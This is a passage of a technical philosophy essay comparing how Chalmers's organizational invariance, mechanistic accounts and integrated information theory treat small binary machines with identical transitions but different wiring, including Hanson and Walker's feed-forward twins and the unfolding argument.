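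Miłkowski makes a more general proposal of this kind. He treats a computer as a mechanism and describes it at three levels: the computing parts and their interactions, the lower-level things that make up those parts, and the wider setting in which the mechanism performs its function. He requires that the parts be identifiable at the lower level, independently of their roles in the computation. An electrical engineer who knows nothing about counting can find the three flip-flops in the tollbooth's circuit, but would have no reason to group the shift-register states 001, 101, 111 and 100 together, so on this view the group does not define a part. Miłkowski allows a part to consist of things in several places rather than requiring it to occupy a single region.

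He also wants implementation to include much that a CSA omits. He imagines a Turing machine of steel and rubber with a head so worn that it tears the paper tape. One could predict the tear from a description of the mechanism but not from the CSA. A CSA also does not specify how long a step takes, although psychologists use reaction times to test which processes the mind uses, as in experiments on mental rotation. On Chalmers's account, a counter that ticks once a second and one that ticks once a century implement the same CSA. If timing and patterns of breakdown are part of the organization, far fewer systems share it, and a silicon replacement for a neuron might have to match the neuron's speed and typical faults.

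Shagrir reports in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that many philosophers have settled on the mechanistic view, and Coelho Mollo calls it particularly promising in *Against computational perspectivalism*. Shagrir himself holds that a system computes partly because its states have meanings. Sprevak also prefers to explain independent components in terms of what physical features represent. He thinks Chalmers's condition is incomplete until someone says objectively what makes components independent.

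The mechanistic view is easier to apply to tollbooths than to minds. Miłkowski stresses that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some capacity, and its parts are the ones that help explain that capacity. A tollbooth's capacity is counting coins, but for a conscious brain we would have to choose a capacity before we could list the parts, and different capacities may involve different parts. Miłkowski also admits that all descriptions of causes depend on a theory, and he relies on the preference for simple theories to exclude artificial ones. That preference is a good guide in science, but it is harder to see why the presence of an experience should depend on which description is simplest.

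A system may also have more than one good division into components. *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* counts the choice of which local causal relationships to mark off from their surroundings among three choices that people typically regard as arbitrary. The shift register and the counter show how much this choice can matter. Treating two of a machine's three bits as a single four-valued component changes the number of dependency arrows as follows.

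| Components | Arrows in the counter | Arrows in the shift register |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate bits | 6 | 5 |
| Bit 1; bits 2 and 3 together | 3 | 3 |
| Bit 2; bits 1 and 3 together | 4 | 3 |
| Bit 3; bits 1 and 2 together | 3 | 4 |
| All three bits together | 1 | 1 |

When the counter's first and third bits form one component, the counter is no longer a cascade. The second bit depends on the first, and the third depends on the second, so each component depends on the other. The counter then has the same dependency graph, with all four possible arrows, as the shift register has when its first two bits form one component. Under these divisions the machines are still not component-wise isomorphic, because the counter's second bit repeats its pattern every four steps and the shift register's third bit only every eight. When each machine is a single component, they are isomorphic in every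 sense.

Even with the components fixed, we can group their physical states in different ways. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that the leading theories of implementation allow one physical system to implement several different complex automata at once. For example, a gate with three voltage levels might output high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If medium counts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes "and". If medium counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes "or". The gate's rule changes with the grouping, even though the components and which ones affect which stay the same.

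Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several automata. If two of them are each sufficient for a mind, he expects two minds, and he suggests ascribing mental properties to a pair of a system and a CSA rather than to the system alone. This is consistent, and it means he doesn't have to find the one correct way to divide a system into components. It also means that his principle should compare pairs, because two brains that have the same organization relative to one division of each may differ relative to other divisions.

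### The length of a step

A dependency graph describes dependencies over one step, so it depends on how long a step is. If we observe a machine only at every second step, we get a new machine whose rules apply the old ones twice. A component can then directly affect others that it previously reached only through an intermediary. More generally, as Aracena and colleagues describe, a graph with an arrow for every path of length k in the original graph includes all the dependencies over k steps. If each component has at most d inputs for one step, it has at most dᵏ for k steps. With 1,000 inputs per component, a component could depend on a billion others after three steps, if there are that many.

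Some of these arrows may be superfluous, because influences along different paths can cancel out. For the counter and the shift register, the one-bit-at-a-time test gives these totals:

| Steps between observations | Arrows in the counter | Arrows in the shift register |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 |

Over two steps the counter adds two, so the first bit stays the same, the second always flips, and the third flips if the second was 1. The arrows from the first bit to the others disappear. The shift register becomes more densely connected, and after three steps every bit depends on every bit. After eight steps both machines return to their starting states. Someone who looked only at every eighth step would see three unchanging bits in each machine and conclude that the machines are component-wise isomorphic.

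Aracena and colleagues use a network's behavior over several steps to learn about its dependency graph for a single step. If a network of n bits has one cycle of four states and all its other states are in cycles of two, then all but four of its states return to themselves after two steps. The two-step map is not the identity, so it can have that many fixed points only if some bit depends on at least n − 2 bits. If each bit has at most d inputs over one step, it has at most d² over two, so d must be at least √(n − 2). In a network of 102 bits, some bit therefore needs at least ten inputs.

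A component-wise isomorphism for one step also holds for any number of steps, since we can translate the states after each step. The converse is false, as the eight-step case shows. Matching two systems over short steps is therefore more demanding than matching them over multiples of those steps. When we describe a Turing machine as a CSA, the dependency graph can change with whether we count writing a symbol and moving the head as one transition or two. Chalmers says in the 2012 paper that this choice matters little, which may be true of what the machine computes.

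A clocked circuit has a natural step, the interval between clock signals. Within that interval, signals pass through gates that the three-bit description leaves out. A brain has no clock that updates all its neurons together, and a very short step can leave out dependencies between them. If a signal takes five milliseconds to travel from one neuron to another and a step lasts one millisecond, the dependency graph has no arrow from the first neuron to the second. We capture the dependency only if we count segments of the connecting fiber as components or look further ahead. Two researchers could agree that the components of a brain are its neurons and still draw different dependency graphs because one looks five milliseconds ahead and the other one second.

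## How systems with identical dynamics differ in causal composition

An arrow in a dependency graph connects single components, but two components together can determine something that neither determines alone. Integrated information theory (IIT) therefore covers every group of components. A three-bit machine has seven: three single bits, three pairs and the whole. A system's causal composition is the pattern of causes and effects that these groups have within the system. Albantakis and Tononi measured how much this pattern varies among machines with the same transition diagram. They used simplified versions of IIT's measures, close to standard information theory.

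### What a group of bits specifies

Their worked example has three bits, M, C and X. M becomes 1 if at least two of the three bits were 1, C copies M, and X becomes the xor of M and C. The machine is in state 011, so M is 0 and the others are 1. Its previous state must have been 100, and its next state will be 101.

We find what a group specifies about the past by treating all eight possible earlier states as equally likely and keeping those that fit the group's present values. M = 0 leaves four states, 000, 001, 010 and 100, so M specifies 1 bit. C = 1 also specifies 1 bit, because it means M was 1. Together M and C leave only 100, so they specify 3 bits.

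To find the group's effect on the future, we fix its bits and let the others take random values. Setting C = 1 then raises the probability that M will be 1 from 1/2 to 3/4. Albantakis and Tononi measure such changes by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), where p is the probability of each outcome given the group's values and q is its probability without them. Here the divergence is 0.189 bits.

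A group's irreducible information, φ, is what the group specifies beyond what its parts specify separately. To compute it, we cut the group into parts, combine what the parts specify on their own, and measure how far the result is from the original. φ is the distance for the cut that makes the least difference. For M and C, one such cut lets C specify only M's past value and lets M specify the past values of C and X. C still makes it certain that M was 1, but M alone gives only a probability of 1/2 that C and X were both 0. The parts therefore give the past state 100 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1, so the pair's φ is 1 bit out of its 3.

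| Group | φ about the past (bits) | φ about the future (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| M | 1 | 1.189 |
| C | 1 | 0.189 |
| X | 1 | 0.189 |
| M and C | 1 | 1 |
| M and X | 0.415 | 0 |
| C and X | 1 | 0.415 |
| All three | 0 | 0.415 |
| Total | 5.41 | 3.40 |

The whole machine has a φ of 0 about the past because M and C determine the previous state, so X adds nothing. The two totals add up to 8.81 bits, which Albantakis and Tononi call the machine's intrinsic information in this state. That is more than the 3 bits needed to identify one of eight states, because the groups overlap. For example, C and X each make it more likely that M will be 1, and the total includes both contributions.

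The last step is to cut the machine itself by replacing all the influences of one part on the rest with random values, then measure how much of each total is lost. The smaller of the two losses under the least damaging cut is a simplified version of Φ. In state 011, the least damaging cut stops X from influencing M and C. This removes the information that X, the pair C and X, and the whole machine specify about the future, so Φ is 0.189 + 0.415 + 0.415 = 1.02 bits.

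If some cut removes nothing, Φ is zero. The counter is an example, because its third bit never influences the other two.

### Five thousand machines on one ring

Albantakis and Tononi computed these quantities for all 40,320 three-bit machines in which every state has exactly one predecessor, including the 5,040 that pass through all eight states in one cycle. For comparison, they generated 10,000 deterministic machines by randomly drawing each state's successor, and 10,000 probabilistic ones by randomly drawing each bit's chance of becoming 1.

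In the two random samples, intrinsic information rises and falls with effective information, which measures how well the present state as a whole determines the next if all present states are equally likely. Effective information is 2.5 bits for the majority-copy-xor machine, because two pairs of its states share a successor. It is 3 bits, the maximum, for all 40,320 reversible machines. For the 5,040 on the ring, someone who only watches the machine run also gets 3 bits of predictive information about each next state, so any remaining differences must come from the composition.

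Those differences are considerable. Four of the ring machines have the following intrinsic information in state 011 and the following values of the simplified Φ:

| Machine | About the past (bits) | About the future (bits) | Φ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.92 | 3.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.42 | 3.21 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 5.16 | 3.42 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.66 | 3.77 | 1.50 |

Machine 1 follows the rule (x₁, x₂, x₃) → (not x₁, x₃ xor (x₁ or not x₂), x₂), so it goes from 011 to 111. The first bit alone determines its own next value, and the second bit determines the third's. Given only the third bit, the second has a 75% chance of becoming 0, but it actually becomes 1. All three bits are needed to determine the second bit's next value. In machine 4, by contrast, each pair of bits determines the next value of a different bit.

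Machine 3 has more intrinsic information than machine 2 but no integration. Its first bit influences the other two but flips at every step regardless of their states. In 432 of the 5,040 machines, one bit flips independently in this way, and in another 48, a pair of bits runs independently of the third. So at least 480 of the machines, or nearly 10%, have a Φ of zero.

Taken together, the ring machines do not differ significantly from the other reversible machines, which typically have higher values than the random deterministic sample. The probabilistic machines generally have lower values because noise weakens what each group of components specifies. Averaged over all states, the measures are the same for component-wise isomorphic machines, so the 5,040 ring machines, which have 120 different organizations, can produce at most 120 different results.

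Every reversible machine has a counterpart that goes through the same states in the opposite order. In more than half of these pairs, the two machines differ in intrinsic information, Φ or both. The counter and the shift register are exceptions, since each is component-wise isomorphic to its own reversal. But in one pair that Albantakis and Tononi describe, one machine has seven dependency arrows and its reversal has all nine. The rule (x₁, x₂, x₃) → (not (x₁ xor x₂), x₁ xor x₃, majority of x₁, x₂ and not x₃) has this property. The machine as a whole is reversible, but its second and third bits each combine several inputs into one value that doesn't determine those inputs, so a machine that runs the sequence backwards needs different parts.

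### How the measures have changed since 2019

The current version of the theory, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023), separates two quantities. Cutting the system now gives φ_s, which indicates whether the system is a single whole. Φ is the sum of the φ values of the whole's distinctions (groups of components with their causes and effects) and relations (overlaps between those causes and effects). A system qualifies as a substrate of consciousness only if its φ_s is higher than that of every overlapping system.

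IIT 4.0 also replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a measure of a single state. If p is the probability of the selected next state and p′ is its probability after a cut, the loss is p log₂(p/p′), in units called ibits. We calculate a similar loss for the previous state and keep the smaller of the two. To compare cuts of different sizes, we divide each cut's loss by the number of possible connections it severs, choose the cut with the lowest result, and use its undivided loss as φ_s.

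For the shift register in state 000, one of the best cuts severs five of the six possible connections between different bits, leaving only the one from bit 1 to bit 3. Bits 1 and 2 lose the inputs they depend on, so each has an even chance of taking its correct next value. Bit 3 is unaffected, because bit 2 makes no difference to it while bit 3 is 0. The probability of the next state, 001, falls from 1 to 1/4, a loss of 2 ibits. The loss for the previous state is the same, so φ_s is 2 ibits for the shift register, compared with 0 for the counter.

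The three tollbooth networks in the IIT 4.0 paper show that φ_s does not capture every causal difference between systems with identical dynamics. All three have the same transition diagram and are in state 100. Two have a φ_s of 2 ibits, but one of them has a Φ of 21.01 ibits and the other has a Φ of only 3.64 ibits, because its groups of units form fewer distinctions and relations. The third network has a φ_s of 0 and splits into two smaller systems.

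*Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2026) revises the theory to require that a system provide itself with alternatives as well as select one of them. It measures the availability of alternatives by −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the selected state, and φ_s cannot exceed this amount. In a deterministic machine p is 1, so both −log₂ p and φ_s are 0. The shift register's φ_s drops from 2 ibits to 0, and every other machine on the ring also has a φ_s of 0. Under this revision, the tollbooth networks contain no conscious system at the level of their bits, so the differences between their Φ values no longer indicate differences in consciousness.

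The revision also caps φ_s at the intrinsic information of the system as a whole. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) points out that under IIT 4.0 the losses from a cut can exceed the intrinsic information they are supposed to be part of.

Mayner and colleagues illustrate the new requirement with a single bit that keeps its value with probability p. Its φ_s is the smaller of p log₂(2p) and −log₂ p, which is zero if the bit is perfectly reliable or random and peaks at 0.427 ibits when p is 0.744. They add that a larger unit can have alternatives even if its small parts are nearly deterministic, because many arrangements of the parts count as the same state of the unit.

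### The same comparison with noise

Since deterministic machines no longer differ in φ_s, the comparison has to use noisy ones. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026) applies the revised measure to three-bit networks in which each bit copies one bit correctly 75% of the time. In one network, the bits copy each other around a ring. In the other, two bits copy each other and the third copies itself. From state 111, both networks have the same probability of reaching each next state, yet φ_s is 0.49 ibits for the ring and 0 for the other network. This result is weaker than the 2019 one because the networks' next-state probabilities differ for some other starting states. From 100, for example, the most likely next states differ unless both networks copy the first bit to the same position.

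A two-bit example meets the stricter standard. Suppose that bits a and c exchange values at every step, except that c copies a correctly only 75% of the time. A second machine has bits a and d. At each step, a becomes a xor d, while d keeps its value 75% of the time. If we pair the states by setting d = a xor c, every transition has the same probability in both machines:

| Exchanging machine (a, c) | Most likely next state | Other machine (a, d) | Most likely next state |
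|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 | 01 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

In each row, the remaining 25% goes to the state that differs from the most likely one in the second bit. Under the revised formula, φ_s is 0.415 ibits for the exchanging machine in every state. It is 0 for the other machine because a never influences d. The main finding of 2019 therefore still holds under the revised formula, although the machines first used to demonstrate it no longer do so.

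The kind of noise matters, however. Suppose that each bit of the counter independently takes the wrong value with the same small probability. The most likely errors then lead to the three states that differ from the correct next state in one bit. Because every state is the correct successor of some state, the transition probabilities determine which states differ in one bit, which is enough to identify the bits, apart from their names and the labels 0 and 1. Any other machine with independently updating bits and the same transition probabilities must therefore be component-wise isomorphic to this noisy counter.

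### From causal structure to experience

These calculations do not depend on any view about consciousness. Anyone who accepts the definitions can confirm that machines with the same transitions differ in what their groups of bits specify. The size of the differences depends on choices in the definitions, as the shift register's drop from 2 ibits to 0 shows, but the wiring differs whichever measure we use.

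Whether these differences matter for experience is a separate question, and Albantakis and Tononi's answer depends on their idea of an intrinsic perspective. In the majority-copy-xor machine, the present values of C and X together imply that M was 1 and C was 0. An observer can infer from this that C was 0, but no group of bits specifies the past value of C alone. Albantakis and Tononi conclude that the fact that C was 0 is not available to the system itself, because only a mechanism within the system could make it explicit.

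One can accept the calculation but reject the conclusion, because the machine's next state depends on its whole present state, whether or not some group of components singles out each fact that state implies. Claiming that a fact needs its own group before it can contribute to experience assumes much of what is in dispute.

IIT's supporters argue for the assumption from experience. The theory starts from properties that they consider true of every possible experience, called axioms, and translates each into a requirement on physical systems, called a postulate. The relevant axiom is that experience has structure. Albantakis and Tononi observe that when we look at a scene, we experience many spots of different sizes that touch, overlap and contain one another. Describing the visual field as one undivided state, or as a list of separate spots, would leave out some of this structure. The corresponding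 postulate requires a system to have groups of components that specify overlapping causes and effects.

The axiom is plausible, but it doesn't lead directly to the postulate, and the IIT 4.0 paper presents the step as an inference to a good explanation rather than a proof. Other kinds of structure are possible. For example, the ring of eight states has preserved partitions into two blocks of four and four blocks of two, which every machine on the ring shares. Someone who thinks that only transitions matter could look for the structure of experience in these partitions. They are far too simple to account for a visual scene, but so are the distinctions in a three-bit machine. The two approaches have to be judged by how well they explain experience in real brains, which calculations on small machines cannot settle.

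### Chalmers's components and IIT's units

IIT's analysis covers every group of components, but this adds no requirement to those of David Chalmers, who compares components and their rules. The rules for the single components determine what every group specifies, and IIT's formulas do not depend on the names of the components or their substates. If two systems are component-wise isomorphic and in corresponding states, their corresponding groups therefore have the same φ values, provided that the paired components are the ones that count as the system's units under IIT.

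On both accounts, a component can also matter while it is inactive. In one five-unit network in the IIT 4.0 paper, switching a unit off raises Φ slightly above its initial 10.79 ibits. Fixing the unit permanently in the off position reduces Φ to 3.31 ibits, even though the unit is off in both cases. A fixed unit would also fail Chalmers's independence condition, since it could no longer vary.

Chalmers's principle and IIT differ on whether two systems must match to have the same experience. Chalmers's principle covers only systems that share their organization. IIT identifies an experience with a structure of distinctions and relations, so a different structure means a different experience. According to the IIT 4.0 paper, even a change in the state of one unit typically changes the experience. Losing a neuron that contributes to the structure would therefore change the experience, even if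 the person could not report any difference.

The deepest disagreement is about what counts as a component. Chalmers allows the same physical system to be divided in several ways and is willing to accept that more than one mind may result. Under IIT, only the division with the highest φ_s counts among any set of overlapping candidates. This rule applies to the system's borders, the size of its units and the length of a step. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) give an example in *A macro agent and its actions*, using an earlier version of the measures. They used a network of 72 logic gates to simulate an agent that catches or avoids falling blocks. Grouping the gates into elements of 10 to 17 gates each, and counting four gate updates as one step, gave a higher Φ than treating each gate as a unit.

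Systems with identical dynamics can also differ in which components form the most integrated group. In the four-bit system that Albantakis and Tononi built from an agent and its environment, the agent's three bits formed this group in all 16 states. After a relabelling that preserved every transition of the whole system, the most integrated group included the environment's bit in 11 of the 16 states.

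A device can therefore meet Chalmers's conditions and still fail IIT's. Its parts may correspond one-to-one with the neurons of a conscious brain and respond correctly to every intervention. But if a smaller group of its parts, or a finer division of them, has a higher φ_s, IIT does not count the neuron-like parts as the units of a conscious whole. This is why IIT's supporters deny that a digital computer would share a person's experience merely by running the right program.

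## The case for counting only the transition diagram

Under IIT, two machines can differ in consciousness even if their global states and transitions match exactly. Jake Hanson and Sara Walker regard this as a fault in the theory. They challenge the assumption that a system can have a unified experience only if there is feedback among its parts. To test it, they take a machine with feedback and build a second one with the same number of global states and the same transitions, but no feedback between its parts. They call the second machine a philosophical zombie, the usual name for an unconscious system that behaves exactly like a conscious one.

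### Removing feedback without adding states

The method uses preserved partitions, which divide a machine's global states into blocks so that all the states in any one block lead into a single block. Suppose such a partition divides a machine's 2ⁿ global states into two equal blocks. We recode the states so that the first bit shows which block the machine is in. The next value of this bit then depends only on its present value.

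Suppose we can then split both blocks in half so that the four smaller blocks also form a preserved partition. The second bit distinguishes the two halves of each block, and its next value depends on at most the first two bits. After n such divisions, each block contains one state. The machine is now a cascade of n bits, with as many states as before.

The converse also holds. In any cascade of n bits, states that agree in the first k bits lead to states that agree in those bits, so grouping states by their first k bits, for each k, gives a nested series of preserved partitions. A machine therefore has a cascade version of the same size exactly when its transition diagram allows n nested, preserved halvings. The ring of eight states allows three, which together produce the counter. The first separates even positions from odd ones, the second groups positions that leave the same remainder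 when divided by four, and the third separates the individual positions.

Hanson and Walker's smaller example is a two-bit machine with an AND gate and an OR gate, which follows the rule (a, b) → (a and b, a or b). Its feed-forward twin follows (a, b) → (a, a or b). Their letters for the blocks change partway through the example, but we can work out the matching from the gates. In the first machine, 00, 01 and 11 lead to themselves, and 10 leads to 01, so the blocks {00, 11} and {01, 10} form a preserved partition. The twin's first bit shows which block the first machine is in, so it equals the first machine's a xor b. The twin's second bit can be the first machine's b.

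| AND/OR machine | Next state | Twin | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 01 | 01 |

The AND/OR machine has all four possible dependency arrows. Its twin has all but the one from the second bit to the first.

The main example has three bits, two driven by XNOR gates and one by an XOR gate. XNOR is the negation of XOR, so it gives 1 if its inputs agree. If each gate reads the other two bits, the rule is (x₁, x₂, x₃) → (x₂ xnor x₃, x₁ xnor x₃, x₁ xor x₂). The twin has one NOT gate and two COPY gates, with the rule (y₁, y₂, y₃) → (not y₁, y₂, y₂). To translate states of the first system into states of the twin, we set y₁ = x₂ xor x₃, y₂ = x₁ xor x₂ and y₃ = x₃.

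| Three-gate machine | Next state | Twin | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 110 | 000 | 100 |
| 001 | 000 | 101 | 000 |
| 010 | 011 | 110 | 011 |
| 011 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
| 100 | 101 | 010 | 111 |
| 101 | 011 | 111 | 011 |
| 110 | 000 | 100 | 000 |
| 111 | 110 | 001 | 100 |

Both machines have two cycles of two states, and each state on a cycle has one extra state leading into it. The first machine has six dependency arrows, since every bit affects both of the others. The twin has three, because the first two bits each depend only on themselves and the third depends on the second.

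### When the feedback has to stay

Not every machine has such a twin. For example, a two-bit timer counts down from three (11 → 10 → 01 → 00) and then stays at 00. Its rule is (a, b) → (a and b, a and not b). Any halving puts 00 in a block with one other state. If that state is 01, the other block contains 11 and 10, which lead to different blocks. If that state is 10 or 11, its next state is outside the block, while 00 stays inside. No halving is preserved, so the timer has no two-bit cascade.

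A third bit solves the problem. At each step, the first bit becomes 0, the second copies the first, and the third copies the second. We read the state as "three" if the first bit is 1, otherwise as "two" if the second is 1, otherwise as "one" if the third is 1, and otherwise as "zero". This cascade counts down correctly from every state, but it uses eight states to represent four, and four of the eight stand for "three". A many-to-one matching that preserves transitions, like this one, is called a homomorphism.

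Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite automaton has a cascade that emulates it in this looser sense. Hanson and Walker infer that every system with a positive Φ has a feed-forward counterpart with a Φ of zero, but this doesn't follow if the components have to be bits. The machine (a, b) → (b, a xor b) leaves 00 fixed and sends the other states around a cycle of three, 01 → 11 → 10 → 01. No cascade of bits, however long, can emulate this machine. It would need a cycle whose length is a multiple of three, and every cycle in a cascade of bits has a length that is a power of two, because the first bit repeats after one or two steps and each later bit either keeps the period of the earlier ones or doubles it.

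The theorem covers this machine because it allows a component with three values that steps through them in order. An engineer who builds that component from bits has to reintroduce the feedback. IIT would not automatically accept the component as a single unit, because IIT requires a unit with smaller parts to be more integrated than any system of those parts. Of the 24 reversible two-bit machines, eight have a cycle of three states and one fixed state. The other sixteen have cascade twins of the same size.

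Hanson and Walker concede that some eight-state computations need the full capacity of three bits and require feedback, which in those cases has "indispensable functional consequences". This reduces the number of possible zombies, but their general complaint doesn't depend on zombies, because two versions of a machine can both have feedback and still differ in Φ, as two of the tollbooth networks do.

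### How IIT scores the twins

Hanson and Walker used the 2014 version of IIT. They report a positive Φ for the AND/OR machine in all its states and for the three-gate machine in every state that has a predecessor, and a Φ of zero for both twins.

The results for the AND/OR machine change under IIT 4.0. When a is 0, its next value is 0 whatever b is, and when b is 1, its next value is 1 whatever a is. At least one of these conditions holds in 00, 01 and 11, so in each of these states at least one connection is idle. Cutting it makes no difference, so φ_s is 0. The remaining state, 10, has no predecessor and so no cause to evaluate. Neither the AND/OR machine nor its twin counts as an integrated whole, so this pair no longer illustrates the complaint.

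The two machines in the three-gate pair still have different values of φ_s under IIT 4.0. If a cut removes an input of an XOR or XNOR gate, the gate's next value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The cut that determines φ_s for the three-gate machine severs all six connections, which lowers the probability of the next state from 1 to 1/8, a loss of 3 ibits. The loss for the previous state is only 1.5 ibits, because each recurring state has two equally likely predecessors. The smaller loss is φ_s, so the three-gate machine has a φ_s of 1.5 ibits. The twin has a φ_s of 0, because every part of an integrated system must both affect the rest and be affected by it, a requirement that Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023) explain in *System Integrated Information*.

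But the twin still has two bits connected to themselves. Hanson and Walker's proof that a cascade has zero Φ relies on cutting a system into parts, so it doesn't apply to a single bit. Mayner and colleagues call a one-unit system a monad and count all its intrinsic information as integrated. By the IIT 4.0 formulas, the bit that flips and the bit that copies itself each get 1 ibit, while the third bit, which only copies its neighbor, gets none. The feed-forward tollbooth network in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* likewise breaks up into smaller complexes, the theory's name for systems that qualify as substrates of consciousness. The twin as a whole still has zero Φ, but according to IIT 4.0 it contains two minimal experiences.

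Under the 2026 revision by Mayner and colleagues, both three-gate twins score zero, as all deterministic systems do. The two noisy two-bit machines still differ, since only the one whose bits exchange values is integrated as a whole. But in the other machine, a bit that keeps its value 75% of the time scores 0.415 ibits by itself, as much as the whole exchanging machine. Under IIT, both machines therefore contain a complex, but it consists of two bits in the exchanging machine and one bit in the other, although every transition probability matches.

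### From the same transitions to the same function

Hanson and Walker begin their argument for invariance with the claim that the twins perform the same computation. In their view, a state gets its meaning from its causal relations to other states and to inputs, and choosing a binary code is like choosing a language for a sentence. The twins then differ mathematically only by a permutation of labels.

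But the bits are parts of a device. To turn the three-gate machine into its twin, a technician has to remove three gates and install an inverter and some wires. The two devices also respond differently to interference. From 011, the first two bits of the three-gate machine normally alternate between 01 and 10, but if someone holds the third bit at 0, they stay at 01. In the twin, nothing depends on the third bit, so holding it at 0 from the same starting state leaves the first two bits alternating between 01 and 11 as before. Merely writing "1" for a low voltage and "0" for a high one would change neither the wiring nor Φ.

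Whether the twins "perform the same computation" depends on whether we describe them as finite-state automata or as combinatorial ones. Hanson and Walker acknowledge that one could hold, as IIT does, that the implementation is what matters to consciousness. They object that one can only adopt this view as an axiom, not test it.

Hanson and Walker next claim that the twins do not differ in function. Earlier feed-forward zombies were much larger than the systems they imitated, so IIT's supporters could say that evolution favored feedback because it is efficient. The new twins have the same number of states and need the same memory. Hanson and Walker infer that Φ does not measure efficiency, and that natural selection cannot favor Φ for what it contributes to a computation.

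Twins with equal memory can still need different amounts of hardware. The three-gate machine needs three two-input gates, while its zombie twin needs only one inverter and two plain connections. On the ring of eight, the zombie needs more connections, because every cascade needs six dependency arrows and the shift register needs only five. The twins also fail differently, as holding the third bit shows. Evolution could favor one twin over the other, since bodies have to grow their wiring and survive damage to it, but this doesn't show that it would favor the one with the higher Φ.

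Hanson and Walker also see no reason why feedback should make a system more autonomous, because each twin's present state fully determines its future and a bit that stores one value cannot also store where that value came from. In the preprint of the same paper, they add that every component would have to experience the integration individually. But IIT ascribes experience to the whole system, and a system can have a property that none of its bits records, such as a loop in its wiring.

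They are more cautious about the environment. Their examples have only one input signal, the passage of time, so nothing outside the machine distinguishes one internal code from another. An animal's eyes and muscles connect to particular cells, which gives some components a fixed role. How far this narrows the possible relabellings depends on how many components have such connections. If an outside device reads the third bit of a three-bit machine, a relabelling must preserve that bit's value. This reduces the 40,320 relabellings to 24 × 24 = 576, but only 8 of these respect the division between the other two bits. If devices read two of the three bits, 16 relabellings remain, and only 2 of them are component-wise.

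The three-gate pair passes this test. The third bit has the same value in both machines at every step, so a lamp attached to it would blink the same way in both. Inputs are harder to match. If a sensor flips the third bit while the first machine is at 000, that machine falls one step out of phase, but the same flip in the twin leaves it back on schedule at the next step. To make the twin respond the same way as the first machine, we would have to connect the sensor to its first bit as well.

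Hanson and Walker also suggest that invariance could explain why all human brains can be conscious although their neurons are wired differently. Isomorphism is too strict for this because it pairs global states one to one. If we treat neurons as two-valued components, a brain with one extra neuron has twice as many global states. Two people's brains are therefore almost certainly not isomorphic, and we would need some many-to-one comparison to say what they share.

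### Reports as the only evidence

Hanson and Walker then argue that if the twins function alike, no test could reveal a difference in what they experience. This step resembles the unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog published in 2019. Hoel (2025) restates it in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*. A recurrent network (one with feedback) has a feed-forward counterpart that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, at least to any accuracy we like. We can build the counterpart by making a new copy of the units for every time step, so that each copy feeds only the next. IIT may give the recurrent network a high Φ but gives the unfolded one zero. Since both networks give the same reports, experiments that rely on reports cannot support the theory's distinction.

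Unfolding a three-unit network to cover 100 steps takes about 300 units, and the result does not have a counterpart for each internal state of the original. Hanson and Walker's twins do match their originals' internal states and are no larger, so size cannot explain the difference in Φ.

*Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020) generalizes the unfolding argument. Let o be the data from an experiment. A theory predicts a set of possible experiences, pred(o), from the internal part of the data, such as a brain scan. The experimenter infers an experience, inf(o), from the reports. The data falsify the theory if inf(o) is not in pred(o).

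If we replace the system with another that gives the same reports but has different internal data o′, the inferred experience stays the same. When pred(o) and pred(o′) have no experience in common, the inferred experience lies outside at least one of them, and Kleiner and Hoel call the replacement a substitution. They prove that if internal data can vary independently of reports, and the theory makes more than one prediction, then every possible report has a substitution. It follows that either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong.

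Kleiner and Hoel prove that a theory also fails if it lets reports determine what the system experiences. If the internal data that the theory uses are a function of the reports, the experience it predicts can never vary independently of the experience inferred from the reports. Experiments then add nothing, and the theory is either already false or unfalsifiable. Behaviorism is their clearest example.

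This dilemma is awkward for anyone who uses untestability to defend the transition diagram. The prime tester and the machine that always outputs zero have the same outputs but different transition diagrams, so under a theory based on diagrams, they may have different experiences. No report could confirm the difference. If that is a reason to ignore the wiring, it is also a reason to ignore every feature of the diagram that doesn't affect behavior, which leaves only the minimal FSA.

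In their later paper on the tollbooth, Hanson and Walker address the choice of level. If experimenters infer experience from the finite-state description, the two tollbooth circuits support the same inference while IIT makes different predictions, so IIT is already false. If they infer it from the combinatorial description, which includes the components, the inference draws on the same facts as the prediction, so IIT is unfalsifiable. Hanson and Walker conclude that a theory should be invariant under any change that leaves the inference the same at the chosen level. This is more modest than their 2019 demand because the argument no longer selects the transition diagram, and a separate reason is needed for basing inferences on it.

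Hoel's 2025 paper extends the problem to functionalist theories. For any computable function there is a shortest program that computes it, even if nobody can identify it. If a theory says that a longer program for the same function gives rise to a different experience, the short program serves as a substitution. If the theory always treats the two alike, its predictions depend only on the function. In contrast, Ganesh (2020) argues in *No Substitute for Functionalism* that no substitutions exist for a very broad class of functionalist theories. But a theory must do more than avoid substitutions, since it could do so by basing its predictions only on inputs and outputs, which leads to the other side of the dilemma.

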